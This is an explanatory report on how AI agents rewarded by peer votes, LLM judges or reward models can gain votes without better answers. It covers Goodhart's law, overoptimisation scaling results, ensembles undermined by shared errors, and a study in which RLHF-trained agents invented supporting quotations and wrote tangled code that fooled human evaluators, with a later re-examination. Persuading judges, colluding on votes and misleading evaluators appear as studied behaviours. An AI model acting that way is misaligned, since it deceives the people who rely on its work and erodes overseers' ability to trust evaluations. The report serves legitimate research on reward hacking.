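# Gaming peer-vote rewards: how agents win votes without better solutions

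## Votes as a reward, and how they can part from quality

A peer-vote reward depends on the votes or scores that other agents, models or people give to an AI agent's answers. The agent is usually a large language model, alone or with tools. The voter may be, for example, a user choosing the better of two replies, a second language model grading with a rubric, or another copy of the agent in training. Developers use these rewards to train agents and to choose which of several answers to show a user. In both cases, the votes are a proxy for the quality of the answer, which is harder to observe. An agent can win more votes without giving better answers, and sometimes while giving worse ones.

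### Why anyone pays for votes

In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training by trial and error, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. In a game, the reward is the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that most useful work has no score. Nobody can directly measure how well an agent has answered an email or run a business, because the objective exists only in the user's intentions.

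Some tasks have a ground truth, an independent check of correctness, such as a program's tests or the known answer to a textbook problem. But as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of scoring methods, these automatic checks work only for problems whose answers are already available. A legal memo or a research proposal has no answer key, so someone has to judge it.

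Using votes as a reward relies on judging a solution being easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues assume this is true for many tasks, but they note an exception. To judge a bare "yes" or "no", the voter has to know the answer already, so voting saves no work. They think the assumption holds again if the answer must come with an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than devising one. That is plausible if the agent writing the explanation was trying to get things right, but much less obvious if it was trying to get votes.

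Let Q be the quality of an answer by the standard its users intend, and V its vote score, which is either the share of votes or the average score it receives. A developer who wants Q but can only measure V may use V as the reward, which makes V a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising quality. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where quality stops rising and starts to fall.

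Votes are a reasonable proxy for quality. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI agents set tasks for one another, answered them and marked the answers. Peer scores tracked accuracy closely on two sets of questions with known answers, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics, although the order of presentation, the marker's severity and the visible identity of the author all affected the marks. However, the agents were not being trained to win those marks, so the result may not hold for agents that are.

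### From votes to a reward

The simplest use of V is best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The system draws N answers from one model, voters score them, and the user gets the top-scoring answer. The voter is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score answers or choose between them.

Training goes further because it changes which answers the agent produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the agent is then trained to raise the predicted score, minus a penalty for drifting far from its starting behaviour. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with AI judges. This is cheaper, but the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era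 of Large Models*. They attribute the problem in both methods to compression. A score reduces many considerations to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

*Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025) gives a full example of a peer-vote reward, in which models in a group score one another's answers and the scores become training rewards. Each judge marks an answer from 1 to 5 on each of helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity, and the reward is the sum of the marks divided by 25. Correctness is only one of the five criteria, so the formula allows a wrong answer to receive a higher reward than a correct one. A wrong answer with a 1 for correctness and 5s elsewhere would receive 0.84, while a correct answer with a 5 for correctness and 3s elsewhere would receive 0.68. Whether real judges ever mark so inconsistently is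 an empirical question.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people use it "for control purposes". Most people know a looser version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention that Campbell's law, a similar remark about social indicators and the corruption they attract, arguably came first. They distinguish four mechanisms that the popular version treats as one.

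Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose V equals Q plus an error unrelated to Q. The answer with the highest V then probably has both a high Q and a lucky error. If fifty agents submit essays of nearly equal merit and three voters mark each essay, the winner may well be the one that drew three generous markers. Its quality will be lower than its votes suggest, though choosing it was still better than choosing at random. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this model and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A few greatly overrated answers can therefore do more damage than widespread imprecision in the marking.

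In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes answers into a region where the old relation between V and Q no longer holds. For example, voters may be good judges of one-page proofs, but an agent rewarded strongly enough for their votes may start to produce two-hundred-page proofs that no voter can follow. Votes on those proofs depend on layout and tone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between these two kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes abruptly.

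Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives an example that applies directly to peer votes. Informative answers tend to be long, so voters or a reward model may come to favour length. An agent can then win votes by padding its answers without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the supposedly historical case of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. With votes, the obvious case is an agent that competes for V and gives its competitors low votes. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this effect, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their curves might not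 hold for stronger models.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this division, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first criticism applies to votes, because an agent that flatters its voters and a ring of agents that swap votes would both count as adversarial but need quite different fixes.

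This can happen even when no agent wants to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats it as the literature's shared finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. A small calculation shows that a selection rule with no intentions is enough to produce it.

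### A worked example

Suppose an agent's answers are correct 60% of the time, plainly wrong 39% of the time, and wrong but persuasive 1% of the time. Voters rank persuasive answers highest and plainly wrong ones lowest, with V equal to 0.9 for a persuasive answer, 0.7 for a correct one and 0.2 for a plainly wrong one. The agent produces N answers, and the one with the most votes wins.

A correct answer wins if none of the N is persuasive and at least one is correct. The chance that none is persuasive is 0.99^N. That includes the cases in which every answer is plainly wrong, which have probability 0.39^N and need subtracting. So

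accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.39^N.

This is an instance of a general formula in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). If the possible outputs are ordered from lowest to highest score, each output's running total is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the outputs below it. The chance that an output wins is its running total raised to the power N, minus the running total of the output just below it raised to the power N.

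| N | Correct answer wins | Persuasive wrong answer wins | Winner's expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 85% | 15% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0.83 |

The winner's vote count cannot fall as the number of answers, N, grows, because an extra answer wins only if it gets more votes than the previous winner. Accuracy peaks at N = 5, and from N = 51 onwards it is lower than with a single answer and no voting. Voting helps at first because the common failures are plainly wrong answers, which voters reject. Once those are gone, further selection can only find the rare answers that voters overrate.

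These voters would have looked reliable to a developer who tested them beforehand. When shown one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random from the agent's output, they pick the correct one 97.5% of the time. Across individual answers, the correlation between V and correctness is 0.96.

Training can fail in the same way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the known solution for the idealised form of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(λV) and rescales so that the total is 1. A larger λ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour. With the numbers above, accuracy is 92% at λ = 6 and 52% at λ = 20. Unlike selection, training changes what the agent produces, and at λ = 20 the persuasive answers have risen from 1% of its output to close to half.

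Much of this depends on the set-up. The example assumes that the N answers are independent draws in fixed proportions and that nobody checks the winner. It also assumes that all voters rank the answers the same way, so they make the same mistakes and a panel of a thousand does no better than a panel of one. A larger panel would help if voters erred independently and each preferred the correct answer to the persuasive one more often than not.

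The most important condition is that persuasive answers rank strictly above correct ones. If voters could not tell the two apart and broke ties at random, accuracy would rise towards 98% and never fall. The frequency of persuasive answers also matters. If 39% of answers were persuasive and 1% plainly wrong, instead of the reverse, accuracy would fall immediately, from 60% to 37% at N = 2.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways true quality can change as selection tightens: it can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. Wahi finds two of these patterns in a toy model with five possible outputs. True reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 when the scorer overrates rare bad outputs, but it falls from the start when the scorer overrates the most common bad output. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a rise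 followed by a fall is the common pattern in practice.

### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable with respect to a set of policies (complete ways of behaving) if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that π′ has the higher expected proxy reward and π has the higher expected true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. In the worked example, picking the winner of 16 answers and picking the winner of 4 form such a pair, because the first earns more votes but is correct less often.

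The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms but is rewarded for only some of them. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, since no plan that scores better on those two rooms leaves the whole house less clean. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because that reward ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

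Safe proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. Ranking single answers correctly is not enough. Suppose Q is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a half-right one and 1 for a right one, while voters give 0, 0.9 and 1, which puts the answers in the right order. An agent that is always half right averages V = 0.9 and Q = 0.5, while one that is right 80% of the time and wrong otherwise averages 0.8 on both. The votes favour the first agent, even though its average quality is lower, because voters are too generous to half-right answers.

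By this standard practically every peer-vote reward is hackable, so the standard may not be very informative. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, because training would have to actually reach the bad policy. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement clearly too restrictive. They start from a proxy that correlates with true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent before training. Under their definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

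The votes in the worked example fail this test too, since the policy with the most votes gives only persuasive wrong answers. At N = 16 the agent has passed its peak but is still far better than it was before any voting, so a developer might reasonably accept that result. At N = 100 it is worse than it was before any voting.

### Three routes to votes without quality

An agent can win votes that its answers do not deserve by persuasion, by conformity or through coordinated voting.

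Persuasion wins votes through the answer itself, by leading voters to think the answer is better when it isn't. The 1% in the worked example are of this kind, as are answers that flatter the reader. Persuasion also works on machines. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic search revised the instructions given to a model. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that an LLM judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The model's actual job was to find defects, and its precision at that did not change.

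An agent that conforms gives the answer most voters already believe, so it wins votes without deceiving anyone. Suppose seven of ten voters believe a wrong answer, three believe the right one, and each votes for answers that match their own. The wrong answer gets V = 0.7 and the right one 0.3. An agent that can solve the problem gets 0.4 less reward for answering correctly, so training will teach it to guess what the voters think. The danger is greatest when the voters are copies of the agent and share its mistakes, which is how training a model on its own majority answer can collapse.

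Coordinated votes are cast to help or harm particular agents, whatever the quality of their work. In a group of five agents that score one another, each agent receives four marks. If an honest mark for everyone is 0.6, but two agents agree to give each other 1, their average marks rise to 0.7 without any improvement in their answers. Where only the top-ranked agents get a reward, marking down a rival works just as well. Agents can also learn to vote this way without any agreement. If an agent's reward depends on the votes it casts as well as the answers it gives, training can reinforce coordinated voting like any other behaviour that raises reward. Making voters better at judging answers doesn't solve this, because their votes no longer depend on what they think of the answer.

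## Reward models and panels of reward models

In RLHF, most of an agent's votes come from a reward model, because training needs far more scores than people can supply. The reward model predicts human votes imperfectly, so an agent can exploit its errors in addition to those in the human votes. Researchers first measured overoptimisation carefully with reward models, because they can generate as many scores as they like. An obvious remedy is to use a panel of reward models, in the hope that a bad answer will not score highly with all of them.

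### From pairwise votes to a score

The reward model gives each answer in a compared pair a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts two scores into a predicted vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that A wins 73% of the time when A's score is higher by 1. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the votes people cast.

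Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and eight prefer A. The lead that fits best is ln(8/2), or about 1.39, because the formula then gives 80%. If B beats another answer, C, by two votes to one, B leads C by ln 2, or about 0.69. A's lead over C is then the sum of the two leads, about 2.08, which predicts that A would win 89% of votes against C, although nobody has compared them. A real reward model is a neural network that takes the text of an answer as input, so it can also score answers nobody has voted on, which include nearly all the answers an agent produces during training.

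A reward model's score reflects whatever influenced the voters, including an answer's length. Liu and colleagues note that training constrains only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the model's predictions, which makes it harder to combine several reward models.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to track true quality while an agent optimised a reward model. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.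 An agent then optimised a proxy's score, and the gold model scored the results. In this report's terms, the proxy's score is V and the gold score is Q.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard the agent had optimised. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when the agent answers exactly as it did at the start and grows as its answers become less typical of the original agent. For best-of-N sampling it equals ln N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in gold score since the start, the curves that fitted best were

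best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constant α sets how much quality the agent gains per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N gain is 0.64 at N = 4 and 0.90 at N = 16. It peaks at 1.00 when N is about 147, drops to 0.66 by N = 60,000, and would return to zero at about 24 million samples. In general, the best-of-N curve peaks at half the distance d at which its gain returns to zero, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 37% of its own corresponding distance.

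A curve with two free constants can fit many datasets, so the out-of-sample test matters. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they sampled up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More votes also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger agents did not overoptimise more. An agent of 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. RLHF's usual drift penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though this result may depend on the training settings.

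They link α to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy's only fault were well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. The fall therefore suggests that the agent had reached answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Collecting votes on the agent's new answers and retraining the proxy should then help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k such rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, but it does not reduce the losses that α already includes.

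The gold model is the weak point of this design. It belongs to the same family of models as the proxies, so the proxies may resemble it more closely than they would people. The design also leaves out cases where people vote for an answer that only looks good, because the gold score is correct by definition.

Overoptimization also occurs in newer methods that train the agent directly on pairwise votes, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half a quadratic's.

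### Five reward models instead of one

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, others may not. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models that differed in controlled ways. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times on general text. The five copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising articles without factual errors.

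The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test pairs, which hid how often they disagreed about the best summary. The largest ones predicted votes on Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for models from the same run.

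Each panel had five members, which either all came from the same pretraining run or each came from a different one. The researchers combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of answers on which members disagree. Each model's Bradley–Terry scores can shift by a different constant, which would have made a minimum or median across models meaningless. To prevent this, the researchers added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

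The table gives the share of prompts on which the selected answer beat an answer from the unoptimised agent, for the largest reward models and the plain mean.

| Who selects | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Panel from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Panel from five pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

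The choice of combining rule mattered little, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

Under reinforcement learning, quality peaked later with a panel than with a single reward model. On the dialogue task, cutting the weight of the drift penalty from 0.025 to 0.01 lowered the quality score from 2.32 to 2.25 when the reward came from one large model, but raised it from 2.55 to 2.65 when the reward came from a panel of models from five pretraining runs. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, a similar cut lowered quality in both cases, from −0.46 to −1.78 with one model and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the panel.

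A larger reward model trained on the same data as the panel judged these comparisons, so it may have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also judged the outputs with PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those data, and found more overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues had argued in 2023 that ensembles work well, but their study used artificial labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human votes and reached a less favourable conclusion.

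They also looked for bad habits that every panel member rewarded, and found five:

- On the dialogue task, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, against about 8% in the voting data, where lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence that those summaries copied from the post also doubled.
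- Article summaries became much shorter.
- Article summaries also dropped their numbers, since a summary that commits itself to less contains fewer errors.

Averaging had no effect here because the reward models agreed. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but their members can agree confidently on answers far from anything in their training data. Optimisation moves the agent towards those answers. The weakness persists in newer reward models, many of which, according to Liu and colleagues, lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers changes.

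### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states it, if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, exactly three are right 31% of the time, four 36% and all five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine voters, it is right 90% of the time. If all the voters make identical errors, the majority is right 70% of the time however many there are.

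Real voters fall somewhere in between, and their average accuracy doesn't show which answers they get wrong. Suppose each voter is right 85% of the time on 80% of answers. The other 20% are bad answers that appeal to all the voters, and on these each voter is right only 10% of the time. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. Even if the voters judge each answer independently, a majority of five is right only 78% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 80%.

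That result holds for answers drawn at random, but an agent that optimises for votes will look for appealing bad answers, because voters' errors coincide on them. If it learns to produce only these, it fools a single voter 90% of the time and a panel of five 99% of the time. The panel is then worse than a single voter because the majority outvotes the occasional dissenter.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the same point for numerical scores. They write each judge's score as true quality, plus an error common to all judges, plus an error of the judge's own. When J judges average their scores, the variance of the panel's error is

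Var(common) + Var(own) / J.

Suppose each judge's error has variance 1, and half of that variance comes from error that all the judges share. Averaging five judges' scores reduces the variance to 0.6, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5. If a developer picks the best-scoring of K answers and the errors are roughly normal, the panel will overrate the winner by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's error. For K = 32, the bound is 2.6 with one judge and 2.0 with five. It would be 1.2 with five judges who shared no error.

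Comparing the judges' scores cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate these cases without further assumptions, so someone has to check quality independently of the judges. Some of the combining rules above lower an answer's score when judges disagree, but this catches only the errors that averaging already reduces.

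### How alike do language models err?

A panel of models from different companies may not avoid this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the one with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. More worryingly, accurate models had more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

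Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend and show how it affects votes. They asked LLM judges to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet when the same questions were multiple-choice, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

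Kohli measures how much a panel loses to correlated errors by its number of effective votes, which is the number of independent judges it is equivalent to. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). He gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

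The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94% as a panel. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered little of the shortfall, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The most strongly correlated pair were models from Anthropic and Google.

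Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth and deliberately included sentences on which they disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Ten human annotators were worth between 4 and 6 on the same kind of task, so people share errors too, but less. The comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs the correct answers to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel still protects reasonably well against choosing a poor judge.

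*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a specialised field. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

### What panels of reward models achieve now

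There is good theoretical reason to expect some benefit from averaging over an ensemble of reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close on the answers the agent gave before training, and uses this result to calculate how quickly averaging helps. But averaging can remove only errors that differ between members of the ensemble.

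In practice the benefit has been modest. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 attempts at school mathematics problems by a very small model, which solved only 3% of them per attempt. The panel overrated winners much less than single judges did, but its winners were correct only about 3 percentage points more often. Choosing by the panel's average score picked a correct attempt on 10% of the test problems, although roughly 37% had at least one. None of the five alternatives to the plain mean that they tried, including rules designed to correct for correlated errors, was reliably better at picking correct answers. With such a weak model and only 120 test problems, the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

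Pretraining five models is expensive, which pushes developers towards less diverse panels. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, such as one shared network with several scoring heads, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. Members that share a network also share much of what they learned in pretraining, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, separate pretraining brought the larger gains.

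Using different models does not prevent overoptimisation either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an agent solved school mathematics problems, and its reward was how confident four language models were, on average, that its solution was right. One was the agent's own model, and the other three came from different developers. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the panel's average score kept rising.

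## Convincing but wrong answers

Hacking a reward model does limited harm if the resulting answers are visibly bad, because the developer will reject them. It is more serious if the answers also convince people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that training made an agent's wrong answers more convincing while barely improving its accuracy. Other researchers later found serious faults in part of the experiment, and the two groups still disagree about what it shows.

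### The tasks and the rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is Q. The human reward is 1 if a person working under a time limit judges the answer correct, so its average is V. During training, the agent receives the third reward, an automatic imitation of the human one. The agent never encounters the people who will judge it, so it can learn to mislead them only if they share the weaknesses it finds in the imitation.

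One of the two tasks was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and the most popular wrong one. The agent, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had to pick an option and argue for it. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, a task-specific one based on people's verdicts on such answers and arguments, and a general one based on data from Chatbot Arena, where users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply.

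The other task, APPS, consists of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people checked them. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed its two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Passing every test correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49, so the reward predicted those verdicts better than correctness did.

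In the human study, 35 evaluators from the freelance site Upwork judged the QuALITY answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They assessed answers to 250 questions per task, from the agent before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They were paid more for correct verdicts. QuALITY evaluators had three minutes and could consult the passage, while programming evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

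### What the evaluators approved

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness hardly changed. In the table, the error rate is the share of all answers that evaluators misjudged. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, measured only on questions the agent got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Error rate | False-positive rate |
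|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They put at least as much effort into checking the trained agent's work as the untrained agent's. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers from both, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained agent's programs. Most evaluators were affected, with between 71% and 90% making more errors after the agent was trained, depending on the set-up. The programming result is the weakest statistically, because it depends on ten people and only just passes the usual threshold (p = 0.049).

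The evaluators' comments partly explain how the agent misled them. Even before training, it invented evidence for its QuALITY answers, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the invented quotations and statistics supported the chosen option, the argument stayed consistent, and the remaining fallacies were harder to spot.

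Programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not find a fault by reading the code relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained agent's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained agent's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. This resembles persuasion less than the QuALITY result does, because the agent learned to pass the easy tests it was rewarded for passing, and people happened to check programs in much the same way.

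Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs by examining the agents' internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Training on correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained agents on the oracle reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased far less than with the imitation rewards.

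On QuALITY, the oracle rewarded only the choice of option, so training gave the agent no incentive to improve its arguments. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". On APPS, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. The control therefore shows that votes can fail to reflect a real improvement in quality, as well as rise when there is none. A developer who compared agents by the votes they gained would probably have preferred the ones trained on the imitation rewards.

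Wen and colleagues also took the rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. That is reasonable, but the rise doesn't rule out faults in what the agent and the reward models could read.

### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) re-ran the original study's code, which they had planned to build on, using QuALITY with the general reward model. At first they got the same pattern as the original, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained agents each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting agent supplied with the original code answered B on 88.5% of questions.

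The researchers found two likely causes in the code. During training, the agent received only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average passage. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the shortened stories, and it rated about 86–88% of them as insufficient to settle the questions. The reward model received the question, the options and the agent's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model didn't receive the story either, and had also been trained on examples without it.

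A voter who hasn't read the story has little basis for rewarding a correct answer. Suppose a voter who has read it approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Raising the agent's accuracy from 50% to 72% then raises its approval from 55% to 66%. A voter who hasn't read the story will approve right and wrong answers equally often if the arguments for them sound equally good, so the agent can win more of that voter's approval only by making its arguments sound better, not by being more accurate.

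Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version in which both the agent and the reward model saw the full story. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also asked the agent to reason before choosing an option and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The agent's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and its reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

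### Did the missing text cause the hacking?

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the reward hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due" to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, but their experiments don't establish this. In one further run, they restored both faults while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but by their definition the hacking did not return.

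| | Text missing, as in the original | Full story for agent and reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, revised prompts | Accuracy near chance, no hacking by their definition | Reward and accuracy both rise |

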